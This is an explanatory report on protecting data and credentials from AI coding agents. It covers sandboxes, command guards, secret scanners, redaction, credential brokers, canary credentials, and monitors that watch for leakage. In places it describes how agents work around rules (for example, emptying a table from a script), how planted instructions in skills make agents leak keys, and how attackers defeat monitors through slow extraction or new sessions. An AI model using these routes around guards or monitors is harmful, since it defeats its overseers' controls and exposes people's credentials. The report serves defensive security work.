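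A backup is separate if the agent's credentials can't delete it, so a copy in another building doesn't count if the same access token can erase both it and the original. More frequent backups reduce how much the team can lose. With one backup a day, a deletion can destroy up to 24 hours of new records, or 12 hours on average if it is equally likely at any time. OpenAI advises Codex users to commit their work frequently for a similar reason. The developer should also send those commits to a server where the agent can't delete them.

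With delayed deletion, a service accepts the request but keeps the data for a set period. This helps only if someone notices in time and the delay covers the operation. Railway's delay applied to deleting volumes, so it did not help the customer who had dropped a database's contents. A delay can also interfere with deletions that people want, such as erasing a former customer's records.

Of the three, only a narrow credential also helps against leaks, because it can reduce how much the agent is able to read.

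### One task, five protections

The agent investigating the failing payment test was going to empty a database table. Suppose it assumed the table was in a test database, but the project's settings pointed to production.

| Protection | What it decides on | Who enforces it | How it could save the table | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction never to change production data | The model's understanding of the task | The model | The agent checks the address and stops | The agent keeps assuming it is a test database |
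| Command guard | Mainly the command's text | Software at a hook | A database rule blocks the command | The agent empties the table from a script |
| Approval | The prompt and what the developer knows | The harness, which waits for an answer | The developer recognises the production address | The developer approves without reading |
| Sandbox | The file or network address | The operating system and a network filter | The filter refuses to connect to the production server | The team has allowed that server or runs database scripts outside the sandbox |
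| Limits on damage | The credential's permissions and the copies that exist | The database and the backup service | A read-only account can't empty the table, or a backup restores it | The account can delete both the table and its backups |

The read-only account and the network filter can work even if both the agent and the developer wrongly believe the database is for testing. But someone has to set them up beforehand and provide a test database that the agent can change. Without one, the developer may well give the agent a production account with full access to get the test running.

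### Is a guard redundant inside a sandbox?

Some developers may reason that they can skip the guard once they have a sandbox. Their argument has three premises:

1. The sandbox limits everything the agent can affect.
2. Nothing inside those limits would be a serious loss.
3. A guard is useful only for preventing serious losses.

If all three are true, the guard adds nothing.

A sandbox often doesn't limit everything the agent can affect. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover the agent's file tools, and a valid credential lets the agent affect outside services. A team can fix much of this by running the whole agent in a container and giving it only credentials with limited permissions.

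The premise that nothing inside the sandbox would be a serious loss is harder to defend, because valuable work is often inside it. A coding agent has to be able to change the project, and Anthropic warns that no sandbox protects a project folder that the agent can write to. If a developer has been editing for an afternoon without committing, those edits may be the most valuable thing the agent can reach. Codex lets actions inside its sandbox proceed without an extra review, and its read-only `.git` folder protects committed versions but not uncommitted edits. A guard that blocks the deletion of source folders could save those edits.

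If an agent works on a disposable copy, the developer's files survive whatever it does to that copy. Terok does this by giving each task its own repository and container. The agent can still destroy its own unsaved work, which may have taken hours to compute, and anything it can reach with its credentials.

A guard is useful mainly for preventing serious losses. It can also save time by suggesting a safer command before the agent ruins a copy and has to start again, but few teams would install one just for that.

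Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use rules about commands as well as sandboxing. When Claude Code automatically approves sandboxed commands, it still applies the user's deny rules and sends deletions that target critical locations through the usual permission process. In Codex, rules can allow or forbid particular commands outside the sandbox, or require the user's approval first.

A team can reasonably do without a guard if its agent works on disposable copies and has no credential that can do serious damage. If the agent works in a developer's own project folder, the guard is worth keeping even with a sandbox, but it is a poor substitute for one because an agent can often find another way to do what a rule forbids. In 2026, agents reached outside systems during tests, so nobody should rely on starter controls to contain a capable agent.

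## What counts as a secret and how software recognises one

A redaction filter can remove only the secrets it recognises. When the agent investigating the failing payment test reads a configuration file, the filter has to distinguish the payment provider's key from web addresses, version numbers and identifiers, some of which look just as random.

### What makes a value secret

A secret is anything that gives access to whoever holds it. Passwords, keys and tokens are secrets, and so is a link that opens a private document for anyone who has it. If a secret leaks, its owner can normally cancel it, which makes it useless, and issue a new one.

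Personal data and confidential text differ from secrets such as passwords. A customer's home address identifies someone, and a draft merger announcement could move a share price, but a stranger can't use either to log in, and nobody can cancel them after a leak.

A string is a secret if some system accepts it to grant access, whether or not it looks random. For example, `bluebird7` is a secret if it opens a database. A file hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents, looks like a key but grants no access. Because the string itself doesn't show whether a system accepts it, software has to infer this from the string's format, its randomness and the words around it, or check with the system that issued it.

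### Known formats

Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix, which a scanner can find with a text pattern. GitHub's older access tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters (digits and the letters a to f) with no prefix, which GitHub says made them indistinguishable from hashes. GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) announced new tokens that start with a prefix such as `ghp_`. The underscore is useful because it never occurs in hashes or in Base64, a common way of writing data as text. GitHub expected the prefix alone to reduce false positives to 0.5%.

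The last six characters of a new GitHub token are a checksum that GitHub calculates from the rest. A scanner can repeat the calculation without contacting GitHub, and a random token would pass only about once in 4.3 billion tries. Microsoft's *GitHub personal access token* explains that the company's detection service needs no supporting evidence for types of secret with a checksum.

A pattern finds only the formats it was written to match. A token encoded in Base64 no longer matches the pattern for its original form, so GitHub (2025) had to extend its scanner to detect Base64-encoded GitHub tokens. Betterleaks, a newer open-source scanner, also handles secrets encoded two or three times, according to Help Net Security's *Betterleaks*.

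Small errors in a pattern can also cause misses. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from scanners' own rules and placed them in different surroundings, such as quoted assignments, web addresses and configuration files. In a scanner Mishra wrote, the right rule recognised more than 99.7% of keys in ten kinds of surroundings. But it recognised only 52% of keys that ended in a hyphen, as five kinds of key can. The rules required a word boundary after the key, and there is none between a hyphen and a quotation mark. The scanner therefore missed about one in 64 keys for SendGrid, an email service.

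Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, had a different fault. For six of the nine types of key it could detect, it recognised a key only if a character from a fixed list followed it. Developers usually test a rule on one or two examples in quotation marks, so they can easily miss such faults. Mishra's first attempted fix also looked correct, but it made two rules fail completely on a case they had handled before.

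### Randomness

Scanners can look for unknown formats by measuring how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is one character's share of the string, and the sum runs over all the different characters. The result is in bits per character.

- `aaaaaaaa` contains one character, so p = 1 and H = 0.
- `password` has eight letters. The s appears twice, so its share is 1/4 and it contributes 0.5 bits. The other six letters have a share of 1/8 each and contribute 0.375 bits each. The total is 2.75.
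- `k7Qm2xVb9TzRf4LpWc8N` has 20 characters and no repeats, so every share is 1/20 and H = log₂ 20, or about 4.32.

The formula counts characters but ignores their order, so the first 20 letters of the alphabet also score 4.32. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of `ThisIsAReallyLongString`, which scores about 4.1, close to the score of a random-looking 47-character string.

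A file hash can score as high as a key because the output of a good hash function and a random hexadecimal key both use all 16 hexadecimal characters about equally often. Both approach the maximum of 4 bits per character, so no threshold could have separated GitHub's old tokens from hashes of the same length.

The length of a string also limits its entropy score. The scanner *detect secrets* has default thresholds of 4.5 bits for Base64 strings and 3.0 for hexadecimal ones. A string needs at least 23 different characters to reach 4.5, so even a random 20-character key falls short. A lower threshold would catch the key but also many ordinary phrases. Yelp (2018), which developed the scanner, acknowledged that entropy checks also miss bad passwords, since the method relies on secrets being at least partly random.

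The maintainer of Betterleaks suggests in *Rare Not Random* that scanners should measure how unusual a string is instead. The method uses tokens, the pieces language models divide text into. A common word is often a single token, while an unusual string breaks into many short ones. A string's token efficiency is its length divided by its number of tokens. One made-up key of 24 characters broke into 22 tokens, an efficiency of 1.1, while ordinary English scores much higher.

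On CredData, a public collection of labelled strings from real code, a token efficiency cutoff of 2.5 identified 98.6% of the secrets, and 57.3% of the strings it flagged were real secrets. Entropy identified 70.4%, and 21.1% of the strings it flagged were real. The maintainer chose the cutoff after looking at the same data, so the advantage may be smaller on other data. Token efficiency also misses passwords made of ordinary words. *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs* found that some secrets look random as characters but much less random as tokens. These are among the secrets that code models memorise most easily, and token efficiency may miss some of them.

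### Surrounding words

A weak password is easier to find if the word "password" appears next to it. Scanners can look for such words in a sentence, variable name or setting label. LangWatch, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, uses this method on records of coding agents' work. Its *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes searching first for known formats, then for unfamiliar keys with a prefix and a random body, and then for values that the text describes as credentials.

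The words around a string can make a scanner flag harmless text or miss a real secret. Basak and colleagues found that a rule looking for names ending in "key" or "token" flagged placeholders such as `testkey` and missed secrets with differently worded labels. Another scanner, TruffleHog, looked for strings shaped like GitLab access tokens within 40 characters of the word "gitlab". It flagged part of a documentation address because the address contained both "gitlab" and a run of hyphenated words of the right length.

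A language model can use context more flexibly. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small model trained to sort strings that text patterns had already found. It scored 0.985 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed secrets and false alarms. Half the test set was secrets, so the score is higher than it would be in practice.

### Asking the issuer

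A scanner can also check with the issuer whether a key grants access, which no other method tests. GitHub's *Remediation made simple* (2023) introduced such checks for GitHub's own tokens and announced that checks for secrets from more than 100 partners would follow.

The scanner needs network access to the issuer and has to know who the issuer is. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* points out that DeepSeek's keys and OpenAI's older keys both start with `sk-` and have similar formats. A scanner that guesses the wrong issuer sends a working secret to another company.

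If the issuer confirms that a password works, that is very strong evidence that it is a real secret. Any other result is harder to interpret, because the issuer may be unreachable or the password may work only inside the company's network. A filter in an agent's loop also has to wait for each reply. Live checks are therefore probably better for prioritising past leaks than for deciding whether to let text through.

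### Six hard cases

All the values in this table are invented.

| Example | Secret? | What could mislead a scanner | What could help it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample key in documentation: `acme_live_0000000000000000` | No | It has the provider's format | The repeated zeros, or a check with the issuer |
| A UUID, a standard form of identifier: `3f2b8c1e-7d4a-4e9b-a5c6-0d1f2e3b4a59` | Usually not | It looks random | Its standard shape and a label such as `order_id` |
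| A commit hash, Git's name for a saved version: `9c1e4b7a02d83f56e1a94c70b8d25f3e6a17c0d4` | No | It looks like one of GitHub's old tokens | The word "commit" before it |
| A password in a sentence: "The staging password is bluebird7" | Yes | Its entropy is only 2.95 | The word "password" |
| A connection string, which tells a program how to reach a database: `postgres://app:bluebird7@db.example/orders` | The password in it is | It resembles an ordinary web address | The password's position between the colon and the @ sign |
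| A public key, the half of a key pair that its owner can publish | No | It is long and random, and its label includes "key" | Its first line says "PUBLIC KEY" |

Some UUIDs are secrets, so a scanner that skips every UUID can miss them. Kellezi and Dimitrova report in *Announcing npm’s new access token format* that access tokens for npm, a service for sharing JavaScript packages, used to have the UUID format. LangWatch leaves UUIDs and commit hashes readable because it considers removing too much as serious a bug as a leak. This makes sense for a coding agent, which often needs the exact commit hash for its next command.

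A password in a sentence is harder to recognise. LangWatch removes a value described as a password only if it also looks like a real credential, so it might leave a password such as `bluebird7` in place. A filter without this condition would catch `bluebird7`, but it would also remove "expired" from "the password is expired".

The connection string is easier to recognise by format, but scanners differ greatly in how well they detect it. Basak and colleagues found that TruffleHog detected 98% of the secrets in database and server addresses but only 59% of private keys, while Gitleaks detected 41% of the secrets in addresses and 99% of private keys. A team should therefore choose a scanner based on the kinds of secret its agent is likely to encounter.

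### Why most alarms can be false

Most strings in files and command output are not secrets. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 strings, of which 10 are secrets, and a detector finds 99% of the secrets and wrongly flags 1% of the other strings.

- Real alarms: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- False alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

The detector raises about 110 alarms, of which about 10 are real, so about 91% are false. Catching the 1% of secrets it misses would hardly change that share. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless strings, it would raise about 20 alarms, and about half would be real.

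The language model with an F1 score of 0.985 shows why the share of secrets matters. If its errors were evenly balanced, it would wrongly flag about 1.5% of harmless strings, and only about 6% of its alarms among the 10,000 strings above would be real. But the model examines only strings that already match a pattern, and secrets are more common among those. In SecretBench, a public collection from 818 code repositories, 15,084 of 97,479 such strings, or about 15%, were real secrets. At that rate, about 92% of the model's alarms would be real. This is a good reason to search the text with a fast pattern first and then sort the matches with a slower model.

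Tests of whole scanners show the same problem. Basak and colleagues ran nine of them on SecretBench. GitHub's scanner was the most precise, with 75% of its alerts real, but it found only 36% of the distinct secrets. Gitleaks found 88%, and 46% of its alerts were real. SpectralOps found 67% but raised more than 1.5 million alerts. Basak and colleagues counted any alert not in SecretBench as false, so some of the false alerts may have been real secrets that the collection lacked. The scanners have also changed since 2023. But when Mishra ran a scanner on 292,527 lines of real code in 2026, it raised ten alarms, all false.

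### From source code to generated text

Developers built most of these scanners for source code, where secrets tend to appear in predictable places, such as between quotation marks after an equals sign. An agent may instead put a key in a sentence, a table or a summary of an error. One of the entropy rules that Mishra tested checks only strings in quotation marks, so it cannot find a key written without them.

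A threshold that causes few false alarms in source code may cause many more in a coding agent's output, which can be full of harmless commit hashes, identifiers and file paths. False alarms in a redaction filter remove text that the agent may need, whereas in a code scanner they waste a reviewer's time. A team should therefore choose thresholds by testing the filter on its own agents' records.

### PRISM

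*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a filter that monitors a model while it generates text. When a model copies a key from its context window, it gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step, so the entropy of its predictions falls. The entropy formula is the same as before, but p is now the probability the model gives to each possible next token.

At every token, PRISM measures up to 16 signals and combines them into a risk score:

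r = σ(w·f + b)

Here f is the list of signals, w holds the weight of each signal, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. PRISM lets the token through if the score is below 0.30, masks it if the score is between 0.30 and 0.60, and stops the output if the score is 0.60 or above. Text shaped like an identifier or key had the largest weight, 0.88. Concentration of probability on a few tokens had a weight of 0.78, and low entropy had a weight of 0.55. Seven signals had a weight of zero, and removing them changed nothing.

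PRISM needs the text signals because a model is also nearly certain of the next token when it copies a licence or a file path. In the training data, average entropy was 0.094 for outputs that leaked a secret and 0.183 for clean ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. But both groups varied widely, so entropy alone would misclassify many outputs.

Tapwal and colleagues tested PRISM on four small open models that worked in sequence as planner, researcher, coder and executor, each reading what the earlier ones had written. The 2,000 tasks covered 13 categories, including configuration reviews and prompt injection. The agents could search a simulated company's files, which contained 40 secrets. The weights came from a separate set of healthcare tasks with different secrets.

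The right-hand column below is calculated from the leak rates.

| Defence | Tasks that leaked a secret | Share of leaking tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – |
| Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data | 65.8% | 8% |
| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 10% |
| *detect secrets* | 43.3% | 39% |
| Classifier using decision trees | 19.2% | 73% |
| Model that labels each token | 15.0% | 79% |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 100% |

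Tapwal and colleagues report a recall, the share of leaks caught, of only 0.712 for PRISM, even though it had no leaks. For eight of the nine defences they tested, recall exactly equals the fall in the leak rate, so they appear to have divided the leaks prevented by all 2,000 tasks instead of by the 1,424 that leaked.

The figures on false alarms are harder to reconcile. Tapwal and colleagues report no false alarms in the main test, but about one in seven of PRISM's alarms was false in a separate test on 200 tasks. They also report that 30.8% of clean tasks scored between 0.65 and 0.75, a range in which PRISM is supposed to stop the output, and that PRISM left 89.3% of outputs unchanged, although 71.2% of tasks leaked without it.

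PRISM may have prevented some leaks by intervening before the final output. Of 25 interventions analysed, 18 first occurred at the planner, which had not yet received a secret. Tapwal and colleagues consider this an early warning. It could also mean that PRISM stops work that merely looks risky, which might prevent leaks without recognising a secret.

The conventional scanners ran with their default settings, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do if adjusted for generated text. In another test, *detect secrets* found 98.6% of secrets in their original form but only about 4% after one simple change of spacing, while PRISM still found about 96%. This suggests that the main weakness of *detect secrets* is that it depends on how the secret is written. All the tasks were synthetic, so the leak rates may not hold for real agents.

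The full version of PRISM needs the probability of each token, which commercial model providers may not share. A version that used only text signals let 1.4% of tasks leak in a 200-task test, so much of the benefit may come from better text patterns. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) examines the model's internal activity before it writes anything. Its method distinguished, with high accuracy, harmless prompts from ones that sought credentials, but the paper calls these results preliminary. The method works only on models whose internals the team can inspect, so a team that uses a closed model has to find secrets in the text.

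## Redacting a secret, withholding it, or using it on the agent's behalf

A secret that gets past a filter rarely stays in one place. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides its spread into five stages. First, someone introduces a reusable key. The agent's systems then copy it into the context window, history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages. Third, a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake triggers disclosure or misuse. Fourth, the key authorises whatever its permissions allow. Finally, anyone with a copy can keep using it elsewhere until the owner cancels it. The copying starts before any attack, so a team can prevent much of it by deciding early what the agent can see.

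### How one key becomes many copies

Sonar, which sells code-checking software, gives the example of a developer who pastes a failing request, including its key, into the chat to ask why the service rejects it. Less visibly, an agent can read a key from a `.env` file while gathering context, or a tool can print one. In each case the key goes to the model's provider with the rest of the prompt. It can then remain, often as plain text, in the logs of the provider and of any gateway between the company and the provider.

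*Soei* (2026) reports that 16 of 45 sessions in five months of one developer's agent logs contained strings that looked like credentials, in 1,326 separate records. The agent wrote about 97% of those records (654 messages and 628 tool call arguments), and the other 44 were the developer's own prompts. The logs included 208 matches that were almost certainly real tokens, but only five different tokens, or about 42 matches each. Other developers' logs may look quite different, but these show how often an agent can repeat a key after seeing it.

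Many of these copies stay on the developer's computer because Codex and Claude Code save a log of each session by default, according to *TraceLab* (2026). Checking only the agent's final answers would miss most of the copies. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five older models on 100 scenarios involving private data in general. More than 60% leaked through tool inputs and logs, while the final answers contained almost no private data.

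The harness can also copy a secret without involving the model. In July 2026 a researcher publishing as cereblab found that Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, was uploading entire repositories to the company's cloud storage. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in a test on a 12 GB repository whose files the model never read, requests to the model came to about 192 KB, while a separate upload moved 5.10 GiB. According to Sonar, a fake key and database password in a `.env` file also appeared unaltered in the traffic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes the researcher as saying that the `.env` secret was both in the request to the model and in a stored archive of the session. A hook that monitors tool calls would not have detected the archive's upload.

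### Why printed output reaches the model

Agents also handle secrets in software that other people wrote, such as skills. A skill is an add-on that combines written instructions with scripts, for example to collect data from websites. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace.

Searches of the skills' instructions and code narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. Chen and colleagues ran each one six times with Claude Code in a container stocked with fake credentials, three times with an ordinary request and three times with instructions planted in material the skill would read. Of the skills tested, 1,427 behaved suspiciously, and reviewers confirmed that 520 of those, or 3.1% of the full sample, leaked credentials. They found 1,708 issues in total and judged that 437 of the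 leaking skills were carelessly written and 83 were malicious.

Chen and colleagues attribute 73.5% of the issues in careless skills (1,007 of 1,371) to debug logging, in which a developer prints a value to check it and forgets to remove the line. Those 1,007 issues are about 59% of all 1,708 issues.

If a developer runs a script that prints a token, probably nobody else can see it, but when an agent runs the script, the harness adds the output, including the token, to the context window. One skill for Google Workspace printed an access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones. Once both are in the context, the model can repeat them to anyone who asks, or to an attacker whose instructions it follows.

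The paper's figures for how easily these leaks happen don't quite agree. It reports that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal use, but it also classifies 237 as behaving normally until they encountered planted instructions, which leaves at most 283 that leaked consistently in ordinary runs. An attacker doesn't yet have a printed key just because it has reached the model, but the key can enter the provider's logs without an attack.

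Agents can also post keys in public. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched nine days of posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 matches to key patterns across 101 agents. The paper didn't check whether any of the matches were working keys, and some could be samples, expired keys or invented ones. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, of which only 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. The share on Moltbook could be higher or lower.

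### One request, handled three ways

A team can respond to a secret in three ways:

- Redaction replaces the value with a marker before the text goes further.
- Withholding stops the agent from reading the value at all.
- A credential broker keeps the value outside the model and adds it to requests on the agent's behalf.

Suppose the agent investigating the failing payment test has to look up one failed payment. To do that, it must send the payment provider a request containing the key from the project's configuration file.

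| Response | What the model sees | What the local log holds | What the payment provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The key | The key, once in the file's contents and again in the command | A valid request |
| Redaction | `[SECRET]` | `[SECRET]`, if the harness logs the filtered text | A request with `[SECRET]` instead of the key, which it rejects |
| Withholding | A refusal to open the file | The refusal | No request, or one without a key, which it rejects |
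| Credential broker | A placeholder | The placeholder | A valid request with the real key |

Redaction and withholding both prevent this request, but the agent may be able to find the bug without it. Under redaction, the agent can also run the project's own test program, which can still read the key and contact the payment provider because the filter changes only what the model sees, not the file. If the program then prints the key, the filter has to catch it again. Withholding stops the test program from reading the key only if the restriction also covers programs that the agent starts.

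A redaction filter protects only the places that text reaches after passing through it. LangWatch filters agent records when they arrive at its service, before storing them. Colleagues who open a record see a marker in place of the key, but the model and its provider have already received the key. The system in *Soei* also filters before saving. Its cleaned record of the 45 sessions contained no matches, but the raw logs still held the keys. To protect the provider's logs as well, the filter has to run between the tool and the model, as Chen and colleagues recommend for printed output.

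### Permanent markers and exchangeable placeholders

Nobody can recover a key from a permanent placeholder such as `[SECRET]`, so a stolen record is useless to someone looking for credentials. The placeholder still shows where the secret was, and LangWatch can count leaks from the placeholders alone.

A permanent redaction marker can cause damage when an agent edits files. If the agent has seen only the redacted version of a configuration file and writes the whole file back, it overwrites the real key with `[SECRET]`. If the file held two keys, identical markers don't show which was which. Permanent markers therefore suit logs better than files the agent has to change.

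An exchangeable placeholder stands in for a secret that trusted software keeps elsewhere. The agent can copy the placeholder into a request, and the software replaces it with the real secret before sending the request. The software should do this only for requests to one approved service, so that a placeholder copied into source code stays a placeholder. If it also restored the secret whenever the agent wrote a file, the real secret could end up in the repository.

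Some programs check that a key has the right format and won't start if it has been replaced with `[SECRET]`. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a filter that instead uses stand-ins with a valid format. These also omit labels such as "database password", which would reveal to the model's provider what kind of credential the user has, although according to the paper the format and surrounding text can still reveal this. A realistic stand-in could also set off a secret scanner later, and a colleague might then investigate a leak that never happened.

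### Enforcing a refusal to read

Cereblab told Grok Build not to open a file, yet recovered that file from the upload. The model may never have opened it, since the upload did not depend on which files the model read. Telling the model not to open a file therefore does not withhold it. Even a rule blocking the agent's file-reading tool might not have stopped the harness from uploading the file. The most reliable way to withhold a secret is to keep it off any machine or container that the agent or its harness can read.

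Withholding secrets from an agent can require searching for them first. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell startup files, `.env` files and configuration files that any user on the machine could read. The design moves them all into a separate container that handles requests for the agent.

A scanner can also withhold any prompt or file in which it finds a secret. Sonar describes plugins that do this on the developer's machine and says scanning takes about a tenth of a second per file. For some agents the plugins check both prompts and files, and for others only one of the two.

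Blocking a whole file also withholds its harmless contents. In the payment case, the configuration file might contain a wrong web address or a timeout that explains the failure, and the agent would never see it. A team can avoid this by keeping secrets in a separate file. It can also give the agent a key that works only in the payment provider's test system, if the provider offers one.

### Adding the key at the network boundary

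NVIDIA's OpenShell is a sandbox with a built-in credential broker. The following description comes from NVIDIA's *Providers*, not from an independent test.

When the sandbox starts, OpenShell puts a placeholder in the setting where a program would normally find its key. The program includes the placeholder in its request as if it were the key. A proxy, software that relays traffic between the sandbox and the outside world, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. The proxy has to decrypt the request to do this. If it detects a placeholder but has no key for it, it rejects the request.

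The proxy can replace placeholders in a request's headers and web address. According to NVIDIA, it does not change the request body, cookies or the service's response. Some services expect the key in the body, and for one of them, the search service Tavily, NVIDIA describes a setting that replaces placeholders there too.

Leaving responses unchanged can expose the key, because a service may repeat the request in an error message. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy that checks responses for some secrets. After inserting a user-defined secret into a request, the proxy searches the response for that secret in its original form and three common encodings, and masks any match. Docker warns that the secret may still get through, for example if the service splits it across several fields. Masking can also make the response unreadable to the program that requested it.

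Some credentials never have to leave the developer's machine. SSH, a common way to log in to servers, uses a private key to produce a signature. Docker lets programs in its sandbox request signatures made with that key, but they can't read or copy it.

### The vault experiment of September 2026

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a credential broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. Code in the vault's sandbox chooses a connector, a record that links a stored key to one service. The vault adds the key to requests for that service and is supposed to add it nowhere else.

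One experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and the other used one for GitHub. In each, code in the sandbox searched for keys in the places programs usually keep them. It also contacted unrelated services, including echo services, which return whatever they receive and so would have revealed any key sent to them. The code also had to complete an authenticated request to the right service, because a sandbox without network access would also leak nothing. Kenney and colleagues wrote down the expected result of each check in advance.

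All 16 checks gave the expected result. GitHub recognised the account even though the code held no key, and the echo services returned no key. OpenAI's service had no connector, so it rejected the requests because they had no key. The sandbox also couldn't reach two addresses where cloud providers issue credentials to programs running on their machines.

The request to FRED failed because the vault was set up to send the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately, so the 16 successes don't reflect that one of the two connectors didn't work. The failure also weakens the other FRED results. Without a successful request, nothing confirms that the vault was adding a key that could have leaked, so the GitHub results are better evidence.

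The experiment had no unprotected version for comparison, so it can't show how many leaks the vault prevented. Sixteen checks are too few to estimate how often the vault would fail. Kenney and colleagues didn't test what happens when a service redirects a request or when an attacker controls the approved service. They also ran no prompt injection attacks, and say an established test of these would be the most valuable next step.

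Kenney and colleagues also used their own judgement to rate eight threats on a scale of 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. The rating for a connector with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because a broker doesn't change what a key permits. The rating for secrets pasted into prompts falls from 25 to 4, which seems optimistic because a vault can't stop people from pasting them. Kenney and colleagues also advise teams to detect and block keys in chat messages.

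### The case for redaction

A broker hides the key and still lets the agent use it, so a team might wonder why it should bother with redaction. The argument for redaction has four premises:

1. Secrets will keep appearing in the text an agent handles, even if the team has a broker.
2. A filter can recognise a useful share of them in time.
3. The agent can usually do its work without the real value.
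4. The filter's mistakes cost less than the leaks it prevents.

If all four are true, the team should install a filter.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. A broker manages only keys that somebody has registered with it, and withholding works only for files that somebody has identified or a scanner has caught. Neither covers a key in an unfamiliar skill, and Chen and colleagues found 107 skills with credentials written directly into their files.

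The usual objection to the second premise is that filters miss unfamiliar or altered values. In Tapwal and colleagues' test, changing the spacing defeated one scanner almost completely. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested redaction between agents that work together, using several kinds of protected information. Redaction reduced the share that leaked from 96.7% to 28.3%. The second premise therefore seems true for accidents, in which a key normally appears in its original form because nobody is trying to hide it. It is much less certain when an attacker can get the agent to rewrite the key.

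An agent can find most bugs with a marker in place of the secret, but it can't authenticate a request with one. For credentials the agent has to use, a broker that uses them on its behalf is the better choice. Redaction can also block information that the recipient is allowed to have. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, redacting everything preserved only 20.5% of authorised disclosures. A filter that considered the recipient preserved 94.1% and had a similar leak rate, 29.25%. The 20.5% and 94.1% figures are uncertain because only 10 of the 405 test scenarios included anything the agents could legitimately disclose.

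The fourth premise, about the harm mistakes do, depends partly on how people respond to the filter. If the filter removes a harmless commit hash, the agent may waste a few steps, which is usually less trouble than replacing a leaked key. The team is normally no worse off when the filter misses a key than it would be without a filter. But a team that trusts its logs to be clean may share them more widely, exposing a missed key to more people. The premise holds if the team continues to treat filtered logs as sensitive.

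The argument therefore supports using redaction to protect against accidental leaks, alongside a broker for the credentials the agent uses. Redaction doesn't help with a key that has already leaked.

### Replacing a key that has already leaked

Once a key has gone to a system outside the team's control, its owner should assume a copy exists there and replace the key. The owner normally creates a new key, switches programs to it and then cancels the old one. If someone is already misusing the old key, cancelling it at once is safer, even though some programs will stop working. The owner should also check the service's records for requests that the team didn't make.

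The median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository was 94 days, according to Verizon's 2025 data breach report, which Sonar cites.

People sometimes delete a key from their code without cancelling it. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers removed hardcoded credentials from their skills, but the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. A key in those copies still works unless its owner has cancelled it.

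Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI promised to delete the data Grok Build had uploaded, but that affected developers may still need to replace their keys. Deleting the stored data doesn't remove any copy somebody has already made.

Sonar points out that replacing a key leaves months of old prompts in providers' logs. This hardly matters for the replaced key, because the service no longer accepts it. It matters more for other, unnoticed secrets in those prompts, and for confidential text, which can't be revoked the way a key can.

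### Canary credentials and gradual leaks

A canary credential is a fake secret that a team plants so that its appearance or use reveals a leak. Cereblab used this method when testing Grok Build. False alarms are rare because a canary has no legitimate use. The team also knows the exact string to look for, so it doesn't have to guess whether a string is a secret.

Chauhan and Revankar built a prototype that combines canaries with two other monitors. Its tools get the real credentials from a separate store, while the text the model sees contains canaries. If some real credentials are also visible, an attacker who takes one string at random might take a real one. They estimate the chance of catching such an attacker as

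P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where m is the number of real credentials the model can see, k is the number of canaries and β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked canary. With one real credential, four canaries and a miss rate of 1%, the chance is 4/5 × 0.99, or about 79%. This assumes that the attacker can't tell the strings apart. If a label identifies the real database password, the attacker can take it and leave the canaries alone.

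An attacker may also extract a secret slowly, for example one character per reply, so that no single reply looks suspicious. To catch this, one of the prototype's monitors estimates how much each reply reveals about the secrets and keeps a running total. A reply can add at most log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, and the monitor blocks the conversation at 10 bits, so it can't act before the third reply. It therefore misses secrets that leak all at once, and the other monitors have to catch those.

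Chauhan and Revankar tested the running total on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each. It caught 90%, on average at the ninth turn, while a model that judged each turn separately caught 12%. The set is small, and they wrote it themselves. Every conversation also included attempts to extract a secret, so the test gives little evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary conversations. In the conversations it missed, the attacks came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new session.

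Before each reply, the third monitor compares the model's internal activity with its activity on harmless prompts. In a separate test on single prompts, it caught 88% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. All three monitors together caught 94%, with a false alarm rate of 1.8%. On models whose internals are inaccessible, the other two monitors caught 71%.

The prototype doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. In *Soei*, these arguments made up almost half of the records with strings that looked like credentials. A hook that searches the arguments for the exact text of a canary can cover part of this gap without access to the model's internals.

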